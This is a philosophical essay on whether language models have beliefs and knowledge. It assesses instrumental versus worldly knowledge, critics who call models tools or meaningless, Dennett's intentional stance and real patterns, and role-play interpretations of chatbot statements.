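The stories about Norman, Truetemp and Henry concern people, whose ability to hold beliefs is taken for granted. Whether language models can hold beliefs is disputed. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists credit models with limited or full knowledge. Others hold that a model is a tool and that only the people who make and use it know anything. Different critics may deny that a model has beliefs, that it has any skill, that it deserves credit for its correct answers, or that it is an agent at all. Answering one of these objections may not answer the others.

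### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

Much of the recent debate goes back to an article by a psychologist and a philosopher at Yale. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, distinguish two kinds of knowledge. Worldly knowledge is the ordinary human kind, and it depends on a world model, a simplified representation that preserves the causal structure of the thing it represents. A person who knows that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball uses a mental model of how objects move and respond to forces. Instrumental knowledge is knowledge of true statements that a system has because of its abilities, including the ability to do well at a wide range of tasks that people set it in ordinary language. Their argument that language models have it is short:

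1. A system has instrumental knowledge if it answers a wide enough range of questions successfully, with answers that are often relevant and close to the truth.
2. Language models do this.
3. So language models have instrumental knowledge.

The first premise is close to a definition, which makes the conclusion easy to accept but not very informative. Yildirim and Paul's account of what the ability consists of is more substantial. Text on the internet contains many implicit tasks. The abbreviation "TL;DR" often comes with a summary, and a French sentence printed beside its English counterpart is in effect a translation exercise. A network predicts the next word in such text better if it identifies the task. Yildirim and Paul suggest that models infer this "task structure" from the prompt and adjust their predictions to fit. This requires more than a command of grammar, but it may not require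 any acquaintance with the world. A system could learn how phrases in one language correspond to phrases in another without representing the things the phrases describe.

They illustrate the limits of such knowledge with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They asked it ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it answered correctly every time. When they replaced "ball" and "box" with "sphere" and "cube", it answered incorrectly eight times out of ten. They think the model may have been comparing how plausible the phrases sounded, a method that works only for common phrases.

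The result exposes a difficulty in the concept of instrumental knowledge, even though GPT-4 is long out of date and two questions would not show much about it. GPT-4 apparently had instrumental knowledge of a fact in one wording and lacked it in another. Any plausible account of normal conditions would include clear rewordings, so a virtue reliabilist would hesitate to say that GPT-4 knew anything about balls and boxes, and any skill it had was in handling familiar phrases.

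Yildirim and Paul think that training could also produce some worldly knowledge. A network has too few weights to memorise all its training text, so it has to compress it, and one efficient way to compress descriptions of the world is to represent whatever produced them. There are many other ways to compress text, and they admit that their view is a "leap of faith", although experiments on networks trained on board-game moves give it some support. They also expect a network to model the world only in as much detail as its common tasks require, because detailed models take a lot of computation. For example, predicting whether a liquid will flow left or right takes a much rougher grasp of physics than predicting its exact path.

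If they are right about the trade-off, a language model will succeed where a rough model of the world is good enough and fail where the question needs more precision, and its answers may sound equally fluent in both cases. Sosa's theory allows for such uneven skill, since an archer may be competent at twenty metres and hopeless at a hundred. But a claim about what a model knows then has to specify the range of questions it covers.

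### The garden in Okayama

On Yildirim and Paul's definition, a model has instrumental knowledge that the Koraku-en Garden is in Okayama, Japan, if it can give this answer to an ordinary question and has the wider ability to handle many kinds of task. A virtue reliabilist would also require that the model believe the statement and that its skill explain why the belief is true.

The requirement about skill matters because a reliable model can still be right by luck. Suppose a model is generally reliable about Japanese geography but confuses Koraku-en with Kenroku-en, another famous garden, which is in Kanazawa. Suppose it also wrongly places Kenroku-en in Okayama. Asked where Koraku-en is, it outputs "Okayama". The answer came from a generally reliable process, but it is true only because the two mistakes cancelled out, like the two gusts of wind that carry Sosa's arrow back to the target.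 On Sosa's theory, the model therefore lacks animal knowledge of where Koraku-en is.

The belief requirement is harder to assess. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating models as people, Yildirim and Paul coined terms such as "instrumental knowledge" to avoid confusing the abilities of AI systems with human mental states. A separate term prevents that confusion but leaves open whether a model has a functional belief, a state that represents the garden as in Okayama and guides what the model does.

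Any account of functional belief also has to exclude thermostats. A thermostat has a state that varies with the temperature and turns the heating on and off, and the manufacturer gave that state the function of being accurate. On a loose reading, that amounts to functional belief. The definition of instrumental knowledge offers one way to exclude thermostats, since it requires success at many tasks and an ability to infer the current task from context, and a thermostat does only one job.

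Breadth alone may not be enough, since an engineer could put a thousand single-purpose devices in one box. A belief seems to differ from such a collection because its owner can put the same belief to many uses. Someone who believes that Koraku-en is in Okayama can use that belief both to buy the right train ticket and to correct a friend who thinks the garden is in Kanazawa. A model has something comparable if a single internal state underlies all its answers that depend on where the garden is, but it is more like the box of devices if it has a separate association for each way of asking.

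The philosopher Martin Davies described a similar structure in his 1990 account of tacit knowledge. Roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule or fact if one state inside it is the common cause of all the responses that the rule or fact would explain, even if the rule isn't written out anywhere. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) adapts Davies's constraints to current systems and argues that language models can meet them, with preliminary evidence that some do. Such tacit knowledge falls short of what virtue reliabilism requires, because a single state could just as easily cause many wrong answers. But it makes the question about belief specific enough to investigate, and it distinguishes models from thermostats without appealing to consciousness.

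### The map and the abacus

A blunt reply appeared in 2024, in a letter to Trends in Cognitive Sciences, the journal that had published Yildirim and Paul's article. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, write that "the map does not know the way home" and that an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. It takes knowledge to devise and use such things, but the things themselves have none. The letter contains two arguments. The first is about agency:

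1. Only an agent, which does things for ends of its own, can know anything.
2. A language model is a tool. It performs the tasks of the people who build and use it, and has none of its own.
3. So a language model knows nothing.

The comparison with maps is weaker than it looks, because the skill in using a map or an abacus is plainly the user's. A map shows where the roads are, but a person has to find their own position on it and choose a route. With an abacus, the user moves every bead. Someone who asks a language model to translate a letter from Finnish may know no Finnish, and the engineers who built the model may know none either. The writers of the training text knew Finnish, but none of them had seen this letter. If translating it takes skill, it is hard to find anyone other than the model who exercised that skill.

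A pocket calculator is a better example for the critics. It does the arithmetic by itself, its user may be unable to check the result, and hardly anyone thinks it knows that 17 × 23 = 391. So doing the work is not enough for knowledge. Goddu and colleagues would say that the calculator lacks knowledge because it has no ends. A virtue reliabilist could say instead that it has no beliefs, because it uses its states only for the sum in progress. The second explanation leaves open whether language models lack beliefs too.

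Goddu and colleagues also say that a model of something cannot turn into the thing it models. They call ChatGPT "a pretend subject engineered by real subjects". Their general claim is true of only some models. A computer simulation of a storm produces no actual rain, but a computer simulation of someone doing long division does divide. The two sides disagree about whether knowledge is more like a storm or more like division, so the general claim about models cannot settle the dispute.

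Their second argument is about causes:

1. Knowledge of the world depends on grasping what makes things happen and what would change them.
2. That grasp comes from acting and seeing what difference the action makes. No amount of prediction can supply it.
3. Language models only predict what comes next.
4. So language models have no knowledge of the world.

They ask the reader to imagine coloured lights on a wall that repeatedly go green, yellow, red. An observer can predict the next colour without realising that a traffic light outside produces the pattern, or that the pattern would stop without it. They say evidence from developmental psychology suggests that people develop the concept of a cause from experience of goal-directed actions, both their own and other people's. For the same reason, they object to Yildirim and Paul's use of "instrumental", a term psychologists normally use for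 what an animal learns about the results of its own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food.

The traffic-light example shows that prediction and causal understanding are different, but not that the observer knows nothing. After watching the lights long enough, the observer presumably knows that green comes after red, through an ordinary skill at noticing patterns. The first premise is therefore too broad. Supplying much of what people want from a language model, such as the location of a garden or the date of a treaty, requires little grasp of causes.

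The second premise is open to question even for causal knowledge. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer learned it from what others said or wrote. Goddu and colleagues could reply that these people already had the concept of a cause from acting in the world, and that testimony only told them where to apply it. The reply is reasonable, but it rests on evidence about how children acquire the concept. That evidence does not rule out acquiring it in another way, for instance from the enormous number of texts in which people describe what they did and what happened as a result.

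The third premise is also not true of every stage of training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, and its weights change according to the score the answer receives. This is closer to the rat and its lever than to watching lights on a wall, though it is unclear how much a network learns about causes this way.

### Aims, functions and long tasks

The argument about agency is the more serious of the two for virtue reliabilism, because Sosa treats a belief as a kind of shot at a target. Goddu and colleagues say that models "do not really do anything at all", which would mean there is no shot to assess. However, a functional belief gets its target from its function, so Sosa's theory does not require a knower to want accuracy or choose its own tasks.

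Critics may answer that a model has only the functions people give it, just as a map has the function of being accurate because the mapmaker gave it one. But functions given by others do not seem to prevent knowledge. On Plantinga's theory, people can know things by using their faculties even if those faculties owe their purpose to God. People also know things while carrying out tasks for others. A trial interpreter, for example, has no stake in the case and translates whatever the witness says, yet knows what the witness means. The interpreter has other aims in life, and a model may have none, but it is not obvious why those aims should affect what the interpreter knows in court.

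Some theories give action a larger role. Piccinini and Hetherington analyse knowing that something is so as a kind of know-how. On their account, knowing a fact means having and exercising the know-how to represent it, ground the representation in the fact, use it to guide action when needed, and store traces of it. Their analysis is about organisms, whose nervous systems control them by building internal models of their surroundings. If it also applies to machines, a chatbot meets the storage requirement most easily, since its weights persist. Its representations are connected to most facts only through what people have written about them. Because it uses these representations only to write text, it can easily meet the action requirement in a trivial sense, but would have difficulty meeting it in a more interesting one.

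Developers now run many models as agents, in a loop in which the model chooses an action, such as running a program or opening a web page, receives the result and chooses again, sometimes for hours. An agent that is repairing software may find that a test fails, suspect a particular line, change it and run the test again. This is much closer to what Goddu and colleagues mean by knowledge of causes, because the agent makes a change and observes its effect. The whole sequence would be hard to describe as guessing what comes next in a text, even though the network still produces one token at a time.

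Long tasks also give better evidence about belief. If an agent finds early on that a file is missing and then avoids every step that needs it, some record of that fact is guiding its behaviour. The record may be in the conversation or in the agent's saved notes rather than in the weights, but a person who relies on a notebook is in a similar position. However, the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a "knowing-doing gap" in models. If an agent correctly states that a file is missing and then tries to open it, the statement is not guiding its actions, which counts against the claim that the agent believes it.

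None of this gives an agent goals of its own, because a user or a company still sets them. Someone who thinks that knowledge requires a life with needs and interests will have no more reason to attribute knowledge to an agent than to a chatbot. Long tasks matter more to a virtue reliabilist, who requires only a function, because they can show whether a model's states guide behaviour as functional beliefs do. The textbook warns that there is little evidence so far on how memory, tools and action affect models' cognitive status.

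### Denials of meaning and belief

Other critics argue that the sentences models produce lack literal meaning. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain kinds of intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have those kinds. The paper denies that a model could borrow its meanings by deferring to human speakers, or that relations between concepts are enough to give words meaning. It accepts that people can still gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, by reading what models write.

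If this argument is sound, a model's sentence about Koraku-en is no more true or false than a pattern of cracks that happens to spell out "Okayama". An accuracy score would then measure how often readers come away with a true belief. That would undermine the most common evidence for models' knowledge, but it would not show that they have none. A dog has no language but presumably has beliefs about where its food is. A functional belief needs a state with content, and that content might come from the state's function and its connections with the world, even if the model's words had no meaning of their own. The paper's argument is about speech, and extending it to internal states would require a further argument.

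In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) also deny that language models have beliefs. In their view, models automate language rather than thought. They describe writing an answer as a random walk on a graph whose points are tokens, connected by lines that carry probabilities. The answer is the path taken. They argue that nothing inside this process distinguishes a true path from a false one, so models should be expected to invent things. Answers fit the facts only when the probabilities happen to match them or when something outside the model imposes a check. They say larger models become more fluent but no better grounded.

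Describing a language model as taking a random walk leaves out the difficult part, which is calculating the probabilities at each step. These depend on the entire text so far and are written P(· | cₜ), where cₜ is the whole context up to that point. There are far too many possible contexts for a network to store a probability for each one, so it has to calculate them. For belief, it matters whether the network represents facts about the world during that calculation. A system could be described as taking a random walk whether or not it did so, and the description therefore does not distinguish the two cases.

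The argument also relies a lot on the word "happen". If a model gives correct answers to thousands of varied questions, coincidence is not a serious explanation. The model's probabilities fit the facts partly because the writers of the training text knew things, and partly because training adjusted the weights until the predictions were good. For mathematics and programming, later training often rewards answers only when they are right. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are correct that settings such as the degree of randomness add no objective connected with truth, but this kind of training does.

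They go on to compare human and artificial judgment in seven respects: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition and value. Some of the comparisons are unequal. In one, a model reads the threat "say that again and see what happens" in a transcript and treats it as a neutral remark, whereas people would hear the tension in the speaker's voice. But a person who had only the transcript would also have to infer the threat from the words. The fair comparison is between the model and that person, because it tests skill at reading rather than access to the speaker's voice.

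The account by Quattrociocchi and colleagues differs from the letter by Goddu and colleagues in what it implies about tools. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that search engines, databases and external memory make a model more convincing "rather than more knowing". That would be true of a model that pasted search results into its answer without checking their relevance, as it was of Calvisius Sabinus and his slaves. A model that used a search to find and correct its own mistake would be harder to dismiss, because the truth of its answer would depend partly on how well it had used the source. Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that models have beliefs or agency. By treating accuracy as coincidence or outside help, they also deny models skill and credit, but these last two denials rest on claims about how models work that experiments could overturn.

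### Reliable without reasons

Hila (2024) is a more moderate critic, who grants that models are reliable but denies that reliability is enough for knowledge. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* distinguishes two views of justification. Internalists hold that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer, while externalists such as Goldman hold that it need not be. Hila argues that models come close to having externalist justification of the reliabilist kind but have no reflective, internalist justification, and that only the latter produces knowledge.

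Hila uses "reflective knowledge" differently from Sosa, for whom it requires a competent grasp of one's own competence. For Hila, a reflective knower understands the basis on which a statement counts as true or, failing that, consistently evaluates the reliability of the source. Hila adds that people have a duty to apply these standards in their own areas of competence. On this view, models reliably transmit information whose basis people have already established. Hila's main worry is that if users accept reliable answers without understanding them, fewer people will be able to say why anything is true, and the professions that depend on such understanding will suffer.

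The worry about users could be justified even if Hila's theory of knowledge is wrong. The theory is demanding. Goldman's believer, who has forgotten the original evidence, can neither give the basis of the belief nor assess the forgotten source, so on Hila's standard that person no longer knows. Virtue reliabilists see this as a reason to reject the standard. Anyone who sides with them can accept most of what Hila says about models and draw the opposite conclusion, because animal knowledge can rest on reliability without accessible reasons.

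Another question is whether models deserve credit for the true statements they produce. If they only passed on what others had established, they would resemble a telephone line, which reliably transmits true statements but knows none of them. Hila's claim that models do only this is plausible for a fact that appears in thousands of documents, but much less so for a new proof or a repair to a program that nobody has seen before, because nobody had established the basis for these in advance. In such cases a model may also write out its reasoning. This suggests that it has access to reasons but does not prove it. Hila describes the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules supplied by human specialists and had a module that justified each conclusion to the user. Few people would say that these programs understood their reasons. It also matters whether the stated reasons are the ones that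 led to the answer.

### The case for full cognition

At the other extreme, Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, credit language models with beliefs, desires, goals and knowledge. They start from everyday observations rather than from a theory of mind. Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone can observe that ChatGPT understands questions, such as what the capital of France is, and answers them.
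2. Understanding and answering belong to a network of connected capacities, which includes having beliefs and acting for reasons.
3. So ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent.

They say that the argument does not presuppose functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. They then respond to critics' claims about what ChatGPT lacks, arguing among other things that it does aim at truth and has evidence that justifies its beliefs. If they are right on both points, a model could satisfy theories of knowledge much stricter than Sosa's.

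Cappelen and Dever argue against two common mistakes. One is to conclude that a model is "just" a text predictor because it predicts text. They point out that a van Gogh is pigment in oil and also a work of art. A more careful sceptic might add that text prediction fully explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has conceded that models understand, and if it does not, the sceptic has assumed that they do not, which is the point in dispute.

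The dilemma leaves out a sceptic who describes a model's behaviour only as producing certain strings of characters, which assumes nothing about understanding, and argues that prediction is enough to explain those strings. But the same reasoning would cast doubt on whether people have beliefs, since a complete account of someone's nerve cells would presumably explain the sounds they make without mentioning beliefs. To avoid this result, the sceptic has to show that beliefs help explain human behaviour in a way that they do not help explain a model's, and describing how the model was trained does not show that.

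The first premise of the main argument is more vulnerable, because people can be wrong about what they seem to observe. In the 1960s, some users of ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned their own statements back into questions, felt that it understood them. Modern models pass far harder tests than ELIZA could, so the observation is much better supported now. But the support comes more from the tests, and from any evidence about how models pass them, than from the initial impression. Cappelen and Dever are wary of evidence about how models work internally, arguing that it cannot help to discover a model's mental states. This makes their starting point harder to check than necessary. Someone could also accept the observation but reject the second premise, because capacities that always occur together in people may not do so in a machine.

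The other mistake Cappelen and Dever describe is to treat poor performance as evidence that there is no mind. Children make things up, give irrelevant answers and refuse to defend what they say, and adults remember events that never happened, but nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. Cappelen and Dever apply the point to models' inventions and failures of reasoning. It is a good point about minds, since a model that invents a court case may still have beliefs, some of them false.

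Knowledge requires more accuracy than belief does. A child who guesses at the capitals of Europe has many beliefs but may know hardly any of the capitals, even if some of the guesses are right. On Sosa's account, a skill includes reliability in suitable conditions, so frequent errors in those conditions are direct evidence that the skill is missing. Even if Cappelen and Dever have shown that models are thinkers, they would need evidence about the models' accuracy in each subject to show what the models know.

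## The intentional stance and the view that belief is a useful fiction

Philosophers do not agree on a test for belief, which makes it harder to settle whether language models have beliefs. Long before chatbots became common, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a system has beliefs if people can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This is a form of interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that are well explained or predicted by attributing beliefs. Critics often object that Dennett's view makes beliefs useful fictions. He denied this, but some philosophers accept that description of chatbots' beliefs. If chatbots' beliefs are only useful fictions, language models may know nothing, because knowledge requires belief according to virtue reliabilism.

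### Three ways to predict a chess computer

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three stances that a chess player can take to try to predict a computer opponent's next move. From the physical stance, the player works out the state of the machine's circuits and applies the laws of physics. This should work in principle, but no player could finish the calculation. From the design stance, the player ignores the circuits and assumes that the machine will do what its designers built it to do. People take this stance whenever they rely on an alarm clock without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The design stance fails when the machine breaks, so predicting what an alarm clock full of liquid helium will do requires the physical stance.

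A player who takes the intentional stance treats the computer as a rational opponent. The player works out what the computer ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The player might say that the computer will not take the knight because it knows that it would then lose a rook. The player can seldom predict the exact move this way, but can often narrow the many legal moves to about half a dozen.

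Dennett's rule for ascribing beliefs is to start by attributing to a system all the truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. Attributing a false belief requires a special history of how the system came to hold it, and that history consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, Smith may believe a false rumour because he correctly believes that Jones told him, that Jones is clever and that Jones did not mean to deceive him. The rule is easier to apply to some of a language model's errors than to others. When a model repeats a common myth, the history is easy to find because the myth was in its training text. But when it invents a court case, there may be no such history, and the intentional stance then does not clearly settle what the model believes.

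The method can seem to count too many things as believers. A lectern never moves, so one could say it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because this description predicts nothing people did not already know. He counts thermostats as believers, though only of the most limited sort, and sees no sharp line between a thermostat and a person.

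### Real patterns

A test based on prediction seems to make belief depend on who is predicting. Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians who can calculate everything people do from the positions of particles. The Martians would have no use for the intentional stance, so people might seem to have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view.

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. They can predict every movement of his fingers, but unless they also see that countless other movements, by him or anyone else, would have had the same effect on the market, they have overlooked a real pattern. In another example, a human and a Martian watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She asks the caller whether he is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour, and tells him to pick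 up some wine. The human predicts at once that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by tracking, among much else, every vehicle that might hit the car on the way. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, used pictures to explain what makes a pattern real. A program printed rows in which ten black dots alternated with ten blanks, then changed some of the dots at random. The original picture has a very short description. An altered copy needs the same description plus a list of exceptions, and the pattern is still there as long as the description and list together take less space than recording every dot separately. As *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* puts it, patterns depend on whether data can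 be compressed.

Information theory shows how quickly the saving disappears. If a fraction e of N dots is wrong, listing the exceptions takes about N × H(e) binary digits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e). For a picture of 900 dots, that is about 73 digits when 1% of the dots are wrong and 730 when 25% are. When half are wrong, it is 900, so the description saves nothing and there is no pattern left. Ascribing a belief compresses behaviour in a similar way. "She thinks the shop is shut" replaces a long list of predictions about where she will go and what she will say, and it can be a good summary despite a few exceptions.

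According to Wallace, Dennett wanted to escape a dilemma: either beliefs are concrete things, such as pieces of nerve tissue, or they do not exist and no science can use them. To do so, he compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity has no mass or colour, but it helps people predict whether a chair will tip over. He contrasted it with the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose all the socks he had ever lost. That point is equally well defined, but nobody has any reason to mention it.

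Dennett refused to call beliefs useful fictions, but his wording sometimes suggested otherwise. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* he called a centre of gravity "a theorist's fiction". He thought, however, that claims about either can be literally true. It is literally true that some ships capsize because their centres of gravity are too high, whereas it is not literally true that a detective called Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street.

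Dennett described his position as a milder sort of realism. A strong realist thinks there is always a fact about exactly what a person believes, even if the person is confused or self-deceived. Dennett thinks there is sometimes no such fact, because two interpretations predict the person's behaviour equally well and no other interpretation predicts it better. The computer scientist John McCarthy similarly argued in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that insisting on a definition that works in every imaginable situation destroys the concept.

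How much realism this amounts to is still debatable. Millhouse (2021) finds Dennett's commitment unclear and proposes a stricter test, on which a physical system really has a pattern if a short computer program can interpret the system as having it. This test would presumably rule out any interpretation of a language model that made it look consistent only by adding a separate explanation for each inconsistent answer.

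### The drinks machine in Panama

Even a clear pattern in a system's behaviour may not settle what its beliefs are about. A thermostat's state is about a particular boiler only because someone connected it to that boiler. If an engineer connected it to a water tank instead, the same state would be about the water level. Dennett imagines improving the thermostat by adding a camera, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to give the device a different job without changing its insides, so what its states are about becomes more definite.

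In later work he made the point with a machine that sells soft drinks in the United States. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine goes into state Q, which means something like "this is a genuine US quarter". If a worthless metal disc puts it into Q, that is a mistake. Suppose the machine ends up in Panama. Panamanian quarter-balboa coins minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, size and metal as US quarters, so they also put it into Q. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but its job in Panama is to accept balboas, so accepting a balboa is now correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake.

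It is less obvious when the meaning changes. Dennett agrees with Ruth Millikan that the timing depends on why the machine is there. If the owner of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it detects balboas, then its state already means that a balboa is present the first time it accepts one. If the machine arrived by mistake, its state means nothing the first time, but may come to mean something later, once somebody notices that the machine is useful.

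Few philosophers object to saying this about a drinks machine. Jerry Fodor and John Searle, among others, hold that such a machine has only the meaning its users give it, whereas human thoughts have original intentionality, meaning that they are about things independently of anyone's purposes. Dennett denies that anything has original intentionality. He imagines someone who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect their body in the meantime. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans. All its goals ultimately come from the sleeper's wish to survive, but it would be odd to conclude that the robot has none. Dennett thinks people are in much the same position, since natural selection built them in ways that preserved their genes.

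The passage of time changes a language model's situation much as the move to Panama changes the drinks machine's. Suppose a model's weights contain a state that leads it to name a certain person as prime minister, and that person then loses an election. The state has not changed, but it could count as a true belief about who held the office when the developers collected the training text, or as a false one about who holds it now. On Dennett's approach, the answer depends on what people use the model for, and most users want to know who is prime minister today. Unlike the drinks machine, a model can respond to its new situation if it receives some sign of the change, such as the date or a news article. Dennett regards this sensitivity to a change of surroundings as part of what gives a complex system beliefs about its own world.

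A skill depends on its surroundings in a different way. If good counterfeits become common in the United States, the machine's state still means that a US quarter is present, but the machine is no longer reliable. In Panama, the machine can be as reliable as before, although its state means something new. So a change in surroundings can affect what a system believes, how well it knows it, or both.

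### What ChatGPT believed about Balzac

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, applies the intentional stance to chatbots. He distinguishes deep theories, on which beliefs are internal states that cause behaviour, from shallow ones, on which having a belief is being disposed to respond in the right ways across a wide range of situations. He adopts a shallow theory, partly to give language models the benefit of the doubt.

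Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Honoré de Balzac got married. It correctly answered that he married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. It also said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was also in Berdychiv, and that a fan named Sally who wanted to see where he had married should go there. The physical stance is useless for predicting these answers, and the design stance lets us predict only that the model will say something appropriate. We can predict the gist of all of them by ascribing to ChatGPT the single belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv.

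However, the evidence is weaker than it looks. In another trial, ChatGPT said that Balzac had married in Paris. Frankish also explains that a chatbot receives the whole conversation again with each new question. Once ChatGPT had written "Berdychiv", its later answers could therefore have come from that earlier text. A better test would ask each question in a separate conversation. If the answers still agreed, that would be good evidence of a lasting belief, at least by the standards of a shallow theory.

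Beliefs predict actions only in combination with desires, and Frankish sees no reason to think that chatbots want to inform or help anyone, because they have no needs that this would satisfy. He credits them with a single basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The object of the game is to produce responses that people would find cooperative, meaning informative, truthful, relevant and clear. He compares this to a chess computer, which we can sensibly describe as wanting to play chess but not as wanting to pass the time. On his account, chatbots have millions of beliefs but do not really assert or advise anything.

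If this is right, a chatbot aims at truth only because truthfulness is one of the rules, and a request for a story suspends that rule. The chatbot could still have knowledge, just as quiz contestants can know the right answer even if they want it only because it scores a point.

A more serious difficulty is that the chatbot's belief might be about a sentence rather than about Balzac. Frankish took the Balzac example from Dennett, who had read in a Chekhov play that Balzac was married in Berdychiv and never forgot it. Dennett would have bet on the sentence in a quiz, but he called this kind of attitude an opinion and distinguished it from ordinary belief. Someone can have an opinion without understanding much of it. Frankish, for example, would say that quarks have half-integer spin, but could explain only vaguely what this means. He suspects that we could predict a chatbot's answers equally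 well by attributing to it beliefs about Balzac or beliefs about sentences. If so, a shallow theory treats the two attributions as descriptions of the same thing. But knowing that a sentence about quarks is true is different from knowing the physics it expresses.

One way to understand L.A. Paul's objection that interpretationism is too coarse is to consider two systems that give the same answers about balls and boxes, one because it has a model of how objects behave and the other because it has learned how people talk about them. An interpretationist would ascribe the same beliefs to both. Paul and Yildirim would credit the first with worldly knowledge and the second with only instrumental knowledge. The interpretationist can reply that the systems' answers will eventually differ, just as GPT-4's answers changed when "sphere" and "cube" replaced the familiar words, and that this will justify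 ascribing different beliefs to them. This is a good reply if someone asks the questions that reveal the difference. But Paul's distinction concerns why the earlier answers were correct, which a virtue reliabilist also needs to know.

### Unstable answers

A belief can explain behaviour only if the behaviour has a fairly stable pattern. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find the case for interpretationism least certain on this point. They think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world internally, but they leave open whether models have beliefs and desires. For an interpretationist, a system has both or neither. To want something is to be disposed to do what would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, so a system whose actions promote no goals has no beliefs either.

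Goldstein and Levinstein draw some of their evidence from a study by Mei and colleagues of the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. ChatGPT running GPT-3 tended to make a higher offer after playing the second role, while GPT-4's offer did not change. Goldstein and Levinstein see the adjustments as a sign that models can take other agents into account. They give more weight to coding agents, which plan and carry out long tasks. But they note that pretraining, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request all influence what an agent does, and that its behavior may reflect a mix of tendencies rather than a coherent set of goals.

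The main problem with attributing beliefs to a model is that a small change in the prompt can greatly change what it does. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to defend the attribution. One is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so one agent believed that Balzac married in Berdychiv and another that he married in Paris. This may save the claim that there are beliefs, but it is a much weaker defense of the claim that there is knowledge. The agents all depend on the same weights, so if many of them say Paris, the one that says Berdychiv was probably right by luck.

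The other defence is that there is one stable agent with a goal such as pleasing the user, and that it often says things it does not believe. This is possible, but the defence needs independent evidence of what the agent believes. Otherwise a defender could dismiss any awkward answer as a lie.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, think that the burden of proof lies with those who deny that models have minds. People ordinarily ascribe a mind to anything that converses sensibly, and the paper argues that this is reasonable until there is evidence to the contrary. Some failures are weak evidence that models lack minds. Models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few tokens rather than separate letters, so the problem is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People have odd lapses too. Many people, when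 asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, say two, overlooking that Noah built the Ark.

Grzankowski and colleagues are right that such failures are compatible with belief, and some are also compatible with knowledge. Most people who fall for the Moses question do know that the ark was Noah's. But Grzankowski and colleagues also class knowledge with belief and desire as metaphysically undemanding, and therefore fairly safe to ascribe. Knowledge may not require consciousness, but it does require the belief to be true because of a skill. Users cannot usually tell from a sensible conversation whether this condition is met, so the default that Grzankowski and colleagues propose is much easier to defend for belief than for knowledge.

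### Role play and make-believe

According to fictionalism, it is useful to ascribe beliefs to a chatbot but not literally true that it has them. In a similar, well-known proposal, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. Shevlin (2026) explains in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that this lets people use everyday talk of beliefs and goals to understand a chatbot without being taken in by it. Shanahan and colleagues offer the proposal mainly as a helpful way of thinking. Shevlin also considers a stronger view, "mere roleplay", which adds that the chatbot has no mental states at all.

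Shanahan gives the example of a chatbot playing twenty questions. A user asks it to think of an object and tries to guess what it is. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. It apparently never had a particular object in mind and only appeared to have one. The example is much less convincing for a model that writes its choice in private notes and keeps them throughout the game, because those notes would guide its answers.

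Role play is a natural explanation of the false things chatbots say about themselves. Shevlin describes an experiment in which Anthropic had a Claude model run a vending machine business in its offices. The model said it had visited an address in person and would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Ascribing a belief about a blazer to the model does not help predict anything else it could do. It seems better to say that the model was playing a shopkeeper who had a blazer.

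Shevlin adds that models trained on human writing would produce talk about feelings whether or not they had any, so such talk is weak evidence of feelings. This reasoning does not apply to factual beliefs. Training text also explains why a model outputs the claim that the Koraku-en Garden is in Okayama, but the model could still believe the claim, because people ordinarily come to believe things by reading them.

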